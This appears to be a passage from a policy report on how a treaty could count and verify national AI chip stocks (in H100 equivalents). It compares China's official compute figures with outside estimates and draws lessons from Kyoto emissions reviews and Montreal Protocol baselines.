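To convert the total, an analyst needs to know the bit length of the numbers the chips process. According to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), China's National Data Administration, a separate agency, gave 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025 and specified 16-bit numbers. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) also labels the ministry's June 2025 figure as 16-bit. At an H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the September total equals about 2.6 million H100s. The result in 8-bit H100e is similar because the main Nvidia and Huawei chips in China, like the H100, run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

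| End of | Official AI compute (EFLOPS) | H100e (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The September 2025 figure follows from the growth rate that the ministry announced a year later. The March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

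The table starts in March 2025 because earlier figures used a different unit. At the end of 2024 the ministry counted 90 EFLOPS of AI compute, out of 280 EFLOPS for computing of all kinds, according to the Fujian government (2025). Reaching the March figure would have required installing the equivalent of 660,000 H100s in three months, which did not happen. The research firm IDC had already put China's AI compute in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, as the reporter 谷 noted, so the ministry probably adopted a unit like IDC's.

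The old unit seems to have been speed with 32-bit numbers. The Beijing government's glossary, *名词解释*, equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers and doesn't mention number length. A Tianhe-2A peaks at roughly 0.1 EFLOPS with 64-bit numbers and 0.2 with 32-bit numbers, so the comparison is correct only for 32-bit numbers. AI chips are many times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers.

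Such a change can badly mislead anyone who compares figures from before and after it. A Chinese plan from 2023, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of 300 EFLOPS in total by 2025, with 35 per cent of it (105 EFLOPS) for AI. The official figure for December 2025 is 15 times that AI target. South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) gives an even larger multiple in its headline, but explains that the Chinese format counts simpler calculations than the Top500 ranking of supercomputers does, which produces much higher figures.

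The rise in late 2025 is also hard to explain. Official compute grew by about 540,000 H100e in the last quarter, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei sold in the whole year. Some of the added chips may have been waiting for installation. The September and December figures also come from different agencies, and officials may have started counting data centres they had previously missed.

A country's compute total can vary widely with the counting method. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives two totals for all Chinese computing in 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025). The total is 230 EFLOPS when counting what data centres had installed, and 435 EFLOPS when counting the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years. A treaty would have to specify the same counting method for every state.

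### How the official total compares with outside estimates

| Estimate, around the end of 2025 | H100e | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 1.6 million | AI compute in China |
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Just over 1 million | Chinese-owned chips, without smuggled ones |
| Epoch AI, including smuggling | About 2 million | Adds the median estimate of smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2.7 million | Adds estimated use of Western cloud services |

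Epoch AI's second figure follows from its statement that 660,000 smuggled H100e would be roughly a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk also made a rougher estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much compute Chinese AI services need. Its two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. However, neither figure is a direct test of the official total, which covers facilities in China.

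The official total is well inside the range of outside estimates, so China does not seem to be grossly exaggerating or hiding its compute. The total is about 600,000 H100e higher than Epoch AI's figure for legally acquired chips. The difference could come from data centres including smuggled chips in their reports, but it could also come from older graphics cards or generous ratings.

The official total is 8 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and 10 per cent of the 16 million in operation. The 10 per cent figure matches Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. If the world stock has since grown at its recent pace, China's share of all chips sold had fallen to about 6 per cent by September 2026. Counting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would raise it to nearly 8 per cent.

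Local figures allow another check. The city of Hohhot had more than 125,000 PFLOPS of compute, 96 per cent of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026). The AI portion equals about 121,000 H100e at 16-bit speed. Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, which is in Hohhot, is 81,000 H100e, which leaves room for the city's other data centres. The top of their range, 141,000, exceeds the figure for the whole city, though the estimate and the city figure may refer to different dates.

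The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the province's AI compute at 65.51 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 4 per cent of the national total. If every province published a figure in the same unit, a certifier could check whether the provincial figures added up to the ministry's national figure.

The ministry also publishes some details that are of limited use. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Even if all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, 10,000 per site would account for only about 400,000 H100e, or 15 per cent of the total. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that computing facilities were 71.4 per cent utilised. The Beijing glossary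 defines a data centre's utilisation as the share of its racks in use, so the figure may measure how full the buildings are rather than how busy the chips are.

### Other governments' figures

Other governments mostly announce plans. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) lists planned investment of $500 billion for the United States, €200 billion for the European Union and €109 billion for France. Converting these sums to H100e requires guessing how much will be spent on chips. The same report puts the EU's compute at 3 to 5 per cent of the world total, a range too wide to show whether an entry-into-force threshold has been met when the total is close to it.

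Britain publishes figures for its public research computers. The government's *Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 plans to expand them to 420 "AI exaflops" (EFLOPS) by 2030. The largest British machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips comparable to H100s and is rated at 21 AI exaflops. That is 3.9 PFLOPS per chip, four times an H100's ordinary 16-bit speed. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the rating, and using Nvidia's higher rating for calculations in which half the numbers are zero doubles it again. The planned 420 exaflops would be about a sixth of China's current compute only if both figures were measured the same way.

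At that rate, 420 AI exaflops are only about 109,000 H100e, or 4 per cent of China's 2.6 million. The figure also excludes every commercial data centre in Britain. If Chinese operators had used the same kind of inflated rating for 16-bit numbers, China's total would be only 1.3 million H100e. A declaration in exaflops is therefore not enough, and states should declare chip models and quantities and leave the conversion to the certifier.

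### What a declaration should contain

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires parties to submit a register after the treaty enters into force and to move every cluster above 16 H100e into facilities declared to an international agency. Parties may not break up clusters to get below the limit. The agency can attend chip transfers, inspect the sites and demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage.

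The draft needs this information to stop forbidden training. A declaration for a compute threshold would also need entries that assign each chip to one state on one date.

| Entry | Why the certifier needs it | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Address and coordinates | To assign chips by location | Satellite images |
| Chip models and quantities | To calculate H100e | Customs and sales records |
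| Serial numbers | To find chips that two states declare | Manufacturers' ledgers |
| Owner, building operator, main tenants | To assign chips by ownership or use | Company accounts, export licences |
| Running, installed or in storage | To apply the treaty's definition | Power meters, site visits |
| Date of the count | To put all states on the same date | Delivery records |

The date of a declaration affects comparisons between states because, at the recent growth rate, world compute rises by 27 per cent in three months. If one state declares its March stock and another its June stock, the declarations will understate the first state's compute by about a fifth relative to the second's. China's ministry took 20 days to announce its September total, so a common reference date with a short deadline looks feasible for a government that already monitors its data centres.

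Consolidating chips into fewer sites would make them easier to count, but it would be a large demand to place on states before the treaty takes effect. It would be easier for each state to submit a list of its sites with its instrument of ratification, and expert reviewers could then check the list. States might object to publishing the addresses of military sites, so parts of the list would probably have to stay confidential.

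### When a false declaration would pay

A ratifying state that wants the treaty to enter into force has a reason to overstate its compute. If the ratifiers actually hold 5.8 million H100e and the outsiders 4.2 million, the ratifiers' share is 58 per cent. To reach a threshold of 60 per cent, the ratifiers would have to overstate their total by about 9 per cent.

One state can do this alone if it exaggerates more. If China were one of these ratifiers, had 0.8 million H100e and declared 1.6 million, the ratifiers' share would rise from 58 to 61 per cent. Outsiders' compute would still be 4.2 million H100e, so even a perfect estimate of N would not reveal the false declaration.

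Outsiders that want to delay entry into force would also overstate their compute. If the ratifiers hold 62 per cent of 10 million H100e and outsiders falsely claim another 340,000, the ratifiers' calculated share would fall to just below 60 per cent. The certifier should therefore not accept an outsider's announcement without evidence that the chips exist.

A ratifier that wants delay has less reason to understate its compute, because it could ratify later instead. States would have a reason to understate if the treaty also charged membership fees in proportion to compute. They would have a reason to declare a high figure if it set future limits in proportion to current stocks. If the treaty used one declaration for both fees and limits, states would face both incentives, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

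Governments also have reasons to overstate their compute that predate any treaty. One of the 13 main targets in China's five-year plan for the information and communications industry is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030 (崔 2026, *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*). Officials judged by such a target have a reason to round up. But the pressure should be mild at the national level, because compute would need to grow by only 37 per cent a year from September 2026 to reach the target, far less than the growth the ministry now reports.

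Operators with smuggled chips have a reason to leave them out of their declarations. Declaring serial numbers could expose their suppliers to American prosecutors, and firms that imported H200s without Beijing's approval could get into trouble with the Chinese authorities. Operators might report more honestly if the treaty body promised not to pass their lists to export-control officials, but the United States would be reluctant to agree.

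### What operators must report today

A government can declare only the computing power it knows about. A Chinese ministry announced in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The new five-year plan calls for more automated monitoring, according to CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). Officials want the monitoring mainly to match idle chips with customers.

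Shanghai Data Bureau and Shanghai Communications Administration's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invites companies to supply compute through the city's platforms, on condition that they report the type and scale of what they have. The notice places no such duty on companies that do not apply. The city also inspects energy use, and under Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), these inspections include computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 2 megawatts, enough for about 900 B200s. Inspectors who check a site's electricity meters could count its chips on the same visit.

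The European Union has the broadest reporting law outside China. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation of 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report to a European database each year. Centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. That much power would run about 230 B200s, equivalent to 570 H100e, so the law covers sites far too small for satellite analysts to find reliably.

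Little more than a third of eligible data centres reported to the database in the first round. Operators report energy and water use, floor area and installed power, among other things, but do not list their AI chips. Installed power is a poor substitute for a chip count, since a megawatt of ordinary servers contains no AI chips. The European Commission publishes totals by country and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so outsiders cannot match them with satellite images. Adding three columns for chip model, quantity and owner would turn the database into something close to a compute register without a new institution, though compliance would still need to be much better.

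In the United States, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, surveys data centres about their energy use. The survey data have the same limits as the European data when used to count chips. Companies may also resist reporting. In 2024 the agency ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use in an emergency survey. The miners sued, and the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

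President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to require anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit speed. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

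Even in full operation, those reports would have given a poor national total, since a company with twenty clusters of 40,000 H100s would have had nothing to report. No current federal rule appears to require operators to report the chips they run inside the country. If the United States ratified a compute-weighted treaty, it could therefore have to collect most of the data for its own declaration from scratch. But the five American hyperscalers own so much of the world's AI compute that a short questionnaire to a few firms would provide much of that data.

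### Counting cloud regions

Some researchers have tried to measure compute without asking operators. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins at the University of Oxford went through the public catalogues of large cloud companies, which list the chips that customers can rent in each "region", a group of data centres in one area. They recorded which countries had regions with AI chips and whether those chips were suited to training AI systems or only to running trained ones. They later found such regions in only about thirty countries, most of them served by American or Chinese companies. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a similar method to measure the public cloud compute available in each country.

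These surveys are cheap, repeatable and independent of governments. They identify both the host country and the provider's home country, which few other sources do. They can show that a state that declared zero has AI chips on offer within its borders.

Cloud catalogues do not show how many chips a region has. A region that offers H100s might have 64 of them or 100,000, and it counts once either way. The catalogues also leave out chips that companies keep for themselves, so Meta's chips would hardly appear, although Meta is one of the five largest owners. Region counts are therefore unusable for measuring the ratifiers' share, because they would rank a country with three small regions above one with a single huge private data centre.

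### Adding up operators' reports

Even if every operator had to report, adding up their reports could overstate a country's total, because several companies can report the same chip. CAICT's 2026 report distinguishes firms that provide buildings and racks, firms that rent out servers, and newer platforms that sell computing by the task. China Mobile and China Telecom run platforms that take in other companies' idle capacity, so both the platform and the owner might include it in their figures.

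Here is what that could look like for an invented data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s.

| Company | Home country | H100s it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | United States | 10,000 |
| Operator of the building | Malaysia | 10,000 |
| Main tenant | China | 6,000 |
| Platform that resells idle capacity | Singapore | 2,000 |
| Sum | | 28,000 |

The simplest remedy is to count only the owner's report. The owner has the invoices and serial numbers and can state where each chip is, so its report works for a location rule as well as an ownership rule. The building's operator would report how much power each customer's halls draw, which would reveal owners that had failed to report. The operator often could not report more than that, because it may have no access to customers' locked racks.

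After collecting the owners' reports, a certifier would remove duplicate serial numbers and add up the remaining chips by country. Leased chips would need a rule on who reports, since the bank that finances them and the company that runs them might both report them, or neither might. Foreign owners would be a bigger problem. If Malaysia ratified and the United States didn't, an American owner of chips in Malaysia might refuse to report to a treaty body, but Malaysia could still require the report as a condition of operating there.

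A rule based on use would require tenants' reports, which are the hardest to get. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100e through cloud services. The gap between these bounds is about 40 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, although the upper bound is a ceiling on what might be available to them, and actual use is probably much lower. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) estimates 1 million for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Cloud companies may know the true figure from their billing records, but they do not publish it. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and a treaty that assigned chips by use would need one in every country with a large cloud industry.

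## How greenhouse gas inventories are checked

Industrialised countries have sent the United Nations yearly counts of their greenhouse gas emissions for decades, and since the early 2000s foreign experts have reviewed those counts. The calculation behind them resembles the one for compute. A national inventory lists a country's emissions by source, and statisticians work out most entries by multiplying the amount of some activity by its average emissions:

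emissions = activity data × emission factor

If a country burns 100 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, coal adds 200 million tonnes to the inventory. A compute declaration uses the same calculation, multiplying the number of chips (the activity data) by the H100e per chip (the factor).

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes the methods for compiling inventories, along with default emission factors for countries that lack good measurements of their own. A country may use its own factor if it can justify it, because coal differs from mine to mine. An H100 chip, by contrast, has the same rating in Brazil and Japan, so a treaty body could publish one table of ratings and allow no national variations.

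The number of AI chips is harder to estimate than the amount of fuel burned. For carbon dioxide from power stations, the UN's review rules treat both the fuel burned and the emission factor as known to within about 10 per cent. Governments have long kept statistics on fuel, but few have any on AI chips, and Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are much less precise.

Industrialised countries must also calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in a second way, called the reference approach. They start from the national fuel supply (production plus imports, minus exports and additions to stocks) instead of adding up what power stations, factories and cars burned. A compute version would compare operators' declarations with the number of chips made and imported, minus those exported. If operators declared 900,000 H100e and the supply figures implied 1.1 million, the state would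 have to explain the difference of 200,000.

### The Kyoto review, step by step

The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012 and let a country that stayed below its cap sell the surplus, so a country could profit by underreporting its emissions. The Bonn secretariat of the protocol's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), organises the inventory reviews. The rules for these reviews are in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

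Governments nominate experts to a roster, and the secretariat picks a team from it for each country. The experts serve in a personal capacity and must pass an assessment. No member may be a national of the country under review or have been nominated or paid by it. Each team has two leaders, one from an industrialised country and one from elsewhere. The same team may not review a country two years in a row.

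The yearly timetable runs from the date when the inventory is due.

| Latest week | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | The team finishes a check that the inventory is complete and in the right format |
| 25 | The team sends the state a list of problems |
| 31 | The state answers and may submit revised estimates |
| 39 | The team recalculates any figures that are still unacceptable and sends a draft report |
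| 43 | The state comments and accepts or rejects the new figures |
| 47 | The team completes its report |

Most teams work from documents, but each country also had to receive at least one visit between 2008 and 2012. Visits need the country's consent. A country gains little by withholding data, because the team must then assume that the estimate breaks the rules. If the team recalculates a figure and the country does not respond, it is treated as having accepted the new figure. If the country objects, the dispute goes to the protocol's Compliance Committee.

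The team's strongest power is the adjustment, which replaces a state's figure with the team's own. The team first recalculates the figure by a simple method, preferably the IPCC's default. If the data for that are missing, the team can extend the state's earlier figures or use an average from similar states. It then multiplies the result by a "conservativeness factor", which shifts the figure to the state's disadvantage.

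| Uncertainty of the figure | Factor for a year under the cap | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 10–30% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30–50% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The factors for the base year, usually 1990, are below 1 because the caps were percentages of base-year emissions, so a lower base-year figure meant a tighter cap.

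Suppose a state reports a million tonnes of methane from coal mines and the review team rejects the whole estimate. The default method gives 1.2 million tonnes. Coal-mine methane is in the most uncertain class, so the team multiplies this by 1.37 to get an adjusted figure of 1.64 million tonnes. The state would do better to submit a sound estimate, and it has six weeks to do so before the team starts calculating the adjustment.

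The factors come from a simple statistical rule. The drafters assumed that the true value follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and chose the point that it has a 75 per cent chance of falling below. If u is the uncertainty assigned to a class (0.4 for the 30–50 per cent class, for example), the formula

factor = (1 + u)^0.344

reproduces the five factors for capped years to two decimal places. The adjustment is milder than it looks, because there is still a one-in-four chance that the true figure is higher.

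A review team may also adjust a state's reported emissions for a capped year only upward, even if it thinks the state reported too much. This makes sense for a cap, because a state gains only by understating its emissions. A state that has ratified a compute-weighted treaty would usually gain by overstating its compute, so reviewers would need to adjust its figure downward.

### What happened to Greece and Ukraine

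Greece changed the people who compiled its inventory while reviewers were examining its first Kyoto report. The environment ministry took over the work from a contractor in early 2007, and by 2008 another contractor had taken over part of it. The inventory due in April 2007 arrived in November. The reviewers couldn't meet the new staff to judge their competence and referred the matter to the Compliance Committee.

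In the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2008) on Greece, the committee's enforcement branch voted eight to one that Greece had broken the rules on national inventory systems. It barred Greece from emissions trading until the problem was solved. Greece's next inventory was due two days before the decision, and the branch ruled that delivering it on time was not enough. Reviewers returned to Greece, found the new system working and published their report in October. The UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored Greece's trading rights on 13 November, seven months after the ban.

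The enforcement branch found that Greece had not shown it could keep producing a reliable emissions total, though it did not find that the existing total was wrong. The equivalent for compute would be to reject a state's declaration because its statistical office could not explain who had counted the chips, even if nobody had a better number.

Ukraine's case was more serious and took longer. According to the UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2011) on Ukraine, the country had failed to collect enough data, use the required methods for some sources, or answer reviewers' requests properly. Earlier review teams had repeatedly made some of the same recommendations. Ukraine blamed the economic crisis for funding delays and said its next submission was much better. The enforcement branch still suspended the country on 12 October 2011, thirteen months after the review team had met to examine the inventory.

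Ukraine regained its trading rights in March 2012. *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (The Moscow Times, 2012) reported that the country had by then sold more than 100 million tonnes' worth of emission units since 2009, more than any other developed country. Nearly all of those sales must have come before the suspension. A treaty that entered into force because of a bad declaration would have a worse version of this problem, since states would already have shut down data centres or opened them to inspectors by the time reviewers finished.

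Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011) also lists Bulgaria and Romania among the suspended countries. But the system was short of experts from the start. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008) records the committee's concern about this shortage and about whether different teams applied the rules in the same way. The first review of the European Community's report took almost fourteen months, against a limit of twelve.

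### Did the reviews improve the numbers?

A discussion paper published by the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, compared the time spent on reviews with their effect. Based on a survey of reviewers and staff, it estimated that reviews of some 40 countries took about 4,000 working days a year in total. Reviewing one country took about 150 working days with a visit and 83 without. These figures are rough because only 46 of roughly 200 people answered the survey.

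To measure the effect, the paper compares the figures countries reported for 2008 in five successive inventories. Most changes were smaller than 3 per cent, with about as many increases as decreases. Most were also within the uncertainty that countries reported, typically 3 to 8 per cent of the national total. The paper therefore proposes a cheaper review in which reviewers spend less time on small problems.

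Review may still have been useful despite that result. Reviewers had been working for years before the first of the five inventories, and governments may have prepared their figures carefully because they knew a team would read them. The study did not compare reviewed countries with similar countries that had no reviews. It also found, more importantly for this report, that reviewers check whether a country followed the agreed methods but do not test its total against independent measurements. If the methods are wrong, a country can pass review with a badly wrong total.

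### What reviewers may conclude under the Paris Agreement

Reviews under the Kyoto Protocol covered only industrialised countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular review to nearly every state but gave the reviewers much less power. Each party submits a biennial transparency report every two years, though small island states and the least developed countries may choose when to report. The report contains the party's inventory and describes its progress towards the climate target it set for itself.

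The review teams resemble Kyoto's, with one leader from a richer country, one from a poorer country, and members from the same UN roster. But under the UNFCCC's 2018 rules, a review must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respect national sovereignty. Reviewers check whether a report follows the guidelines and consider whether the state is meeting its target. They may not judge whether the target or the state's policies are adequate. If a developing country uses a looser reporting rule because it lacks capacity, they may not question that choice.

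If a figure is poor, the review team can recommend an improvement where the guideline is binding and "encourage" one where it is not. It cannot substitute its own number. A compute certifier with only these powers could report that a state had miscounted its chips, but would still have to include the state's figure in the total.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By that date 88 parties had submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025), and 22 more did so by the end of September 2025. In July 2026 the agreement's compliance committee counted 105 parties that had met their reporting duties and 14 that had not, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so some states will owe two at once.

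The reviews are further behind than the reports. Experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. UNFCCC slides in PATPA's *Transparency Outlook* show 130 reports received and another 32 reviews planned for the first quarter of 2026. The UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* dates Portugal's review to March 2026, nearly fifteen months after the reporting deadline. By the end of May 2026, 91 developing countries had submitted a report, but the secretariat had published only 16 reviews of such reports in the preceding year, according to the UNFCCC (2026).

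A shortage of qualified people does not seem to be the whole explanation. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reports that 1,700 experts had been certified as reviewers by June 2025, but the first 50 reviews used just over 300. Consistency between review teams is still a problem, as it was in 2008. The UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* reports that 87 experts who met in Bonn in 2026 had to agree on guidance for eight questions that had come up during reviews.

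### Testing inventories against other evidence

The best-known test of a national total used only the country's own statistics. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated China's 2010 emissions from national energy data and then by adding up provincial figures. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes higher, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions, or 5 per cent of the world total. Much of the gap came from differences in how much coal the two sets of statistics recorded.

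A gap like this proves that at least one figure is wrong without showing which. China later raised its national figure, although it had been reasonable to trust that figure more than the provincial ones. Beijing judged provincial officials on economic growth, and energy use goes with growth, so they had a motive to exaggerate. The New York Times reported in *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (2015) that new official data showed the country had burned up to 17 per cent more coal a year than previously disclosed. The increase for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes. An economic census had found coal use, especially by small companies, that the earlier statistics had missed.

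In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* (2015), Liu, Guan and colleagues estimated that China's 2013 emissions were 14 per cent lower than earlier inventories had shown. They assumed that China used more energy than official statistics had shown, which raised their estimate. But they also measured the carbon in Chinese coal and found emission factors about 40 per cent below the IPCC's defaults, which lowered the estimate by more.

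Air measurements can check the emissions total an inventory calculates, rather than the figures multiplied to produce it. They have revealed large errors in American figures for methane, the main component of natural gas. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) estimated emissions for 2015 at about 60 per cent above the government's inventory. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) covered wells, pipelines and other sites in six regions and found emissions roughly three times what the government's inventory implied.

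The United States had a well-staffed inventory office and had gone through international review for years, but its emission factors were flawed. These factors are average leak rates, which an inventory typically multiplies by the number of wells and valves. A few faulty sites leak so much that ordinary averages miss them. Air measurements are less conclusive for carbon dioxide from fuel, because forests, soils and oceans also absorb and release large amounts of it.

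A compute count should avoid the methane problem if the treaty defines compute by rated speed, because a chip's contribution is then fixed however hard it works. The count is more likely to repeat the error in China's coal statistics, which missed small companies. Small data centres could be missed in the same way, and they are also the hardest sites for satellite analysts to see.

Taiwan's chip packaging output is the closest equivalent for compute to atmospheric measurements of greenhouse gases, because a certifier can compare it with the sum of all national figures. In both cases, a discrepancy in the total would not identify the country responsible.

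### Adapting the review to compute

Kyoto's rules on common methods and foreign reviewers would work for compute with little change. The reviews would also need few staff. At 150 working days per country, reviewing the ten states with the most compute would take 1,500 days, or about seven people working for a year. Reviewing chip counts might take longer at first than reviewing emissions, since neither governments nor reviewers have practice in counting chips.

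The conservative adjustment is the most useful part. If the greater danger is that a treaty takes effect too early, a certifier should adjust uncertain figures down for ratifiers and up for outsiders. For example, ratifiers might have 14 million H100e, of which 2 million are uncertain by 30 to 50 per cent, and outsiders 6 million, of which 2 million are uncertain by 50 to 100 per cent. The ratifiers' unadjusted share is 70 per cent. Multiplying the uncertain amounts by Kyoto's factors, 0.89 for the ratifiers and 1.21 for the outsiders, changes the totals to 13.78 million and 6.42 million. The ratifiers' share falls to 68 per cent, which meets a threshold of 65 per cent but not one of 70 per cent.

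This would reward ratifiers for good records, as it did under Kyoto, but an outsider that wanted to block the treaty could hide its data so that the certifier would raise its figure. The treaty could limit the damage by capping the factor used to raise figures. If the United States ratified alone with 72 per cent of world compute, and the certifier multiplied everyone else's compute by Kyoto's maximum of 1.37, the American share would fall to 65 per cent, still above a threshold of 60 per cent.

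Kyoto's reviewers examined only countries that had joined the protocol. Its entry into force depended on an emissions table drawn up in 1997, so their reviews did not contribute to it. A compute treaty would need reviews before entry into force, and those reviews would have to cover non-members too.

Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for AI compute than it was for emissions. Kyoto's reviewers could see confidential data if they promised not to disclose them, but these data were mostly commercial and rarely had military importance. A list of AI sites could show a rival what to attack or sabotage. The United States might accept a Brazilian or Swiss reviewer in its largest data centres but refuse a Chinese one, and China would probably refuse an American. Rules that balance review teams by region would then matter less than each side's right to object to particular reviewers.

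The Kyoto review timetable is also too slow for compute. A country's emissions inventory for 2024 was due in April 2026, and a review on that timetable would finish in early 2027. Emissions usually change by a few per cent a year, so the reviewed figure is still useful. But if world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a two-year-old figure would be only about 15 per cent of the current stock.

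A country's share of world compute changes much more slowly than its stock, however. China's official total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. At that rate, with the world total growing 2.6-fold, a 10 per cent share would fall to about 9.5 per cent in a year. A treaty could therefore fix a reference date and give reviewers some months to check the figures for it, provided that no country's share was changing fast. The states would have to agree to use the figures for that date even if newer estimates would give a different result.

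## How the ozone treaty set its baselines

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, needed a figure for every country before it could take effect, whereas Kyoto's reviewers checked only the states that had joined. The protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, which fill some fire extinguishers. Both destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) acted as secretariat and compiled the figures.

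### The two-thirds condition

For the protocol to enter into force, UNEP's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications by states or regional organisations representing "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption". The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if this condition had been met and the parent convention was in force by then, or otherwise 90 days after both conditions were met. Because the clause required only an estimate of consumption, an opponent could not block the treaty merely by pointing out that nobody knew the exact figure. But the clause did not specify who would make the estimate.

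The original treaty text (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 50,000 tonnes, imported 10,000 and exported 20,000 consumed 40,000. One country's exports are another's imports, so trade cancels out and world consumption should equal world production. Government experts who met in Nairobi in March 1988 agreed to use production as the indicator of world consumption, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988). That made the denominator much easier to estimate, since few countries made the chemicals.

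For this purpose UNEP counted unweighted tonnes, although some of the chemicals do far more damage than others. The protocol's limits weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 10 for halon-1301. In the 1986 data in UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991), halons make up 2.5 per cent of the tonnage but about 15 per cent of the weighted total. Using unweighted tonnes avoided a dispute over the rating of one halon, which experts had not yet settled.

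Counting chips instead of H100e would work much worse for compute. It would inflate China's share, because each of China's H20s would count as much as a B200, which has about 17 times the rated capacity.

### The accountants' survey

When states negotiated the protocol, the best production data came from the chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, needed production figures from competing companies for its research on CFCs in the atmosphere. Each company sent a questionnaire directly to an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, which published only the totals. *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1982) puts the companies' combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1.4 billion pounds, or 638,000 tonnes. In *World Production and Release of Chlorofluorocarbons 11 and 12 Through 1981*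 (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1982), the chemical company Du Pont then used the totals to calculate how much had escaped into the air.

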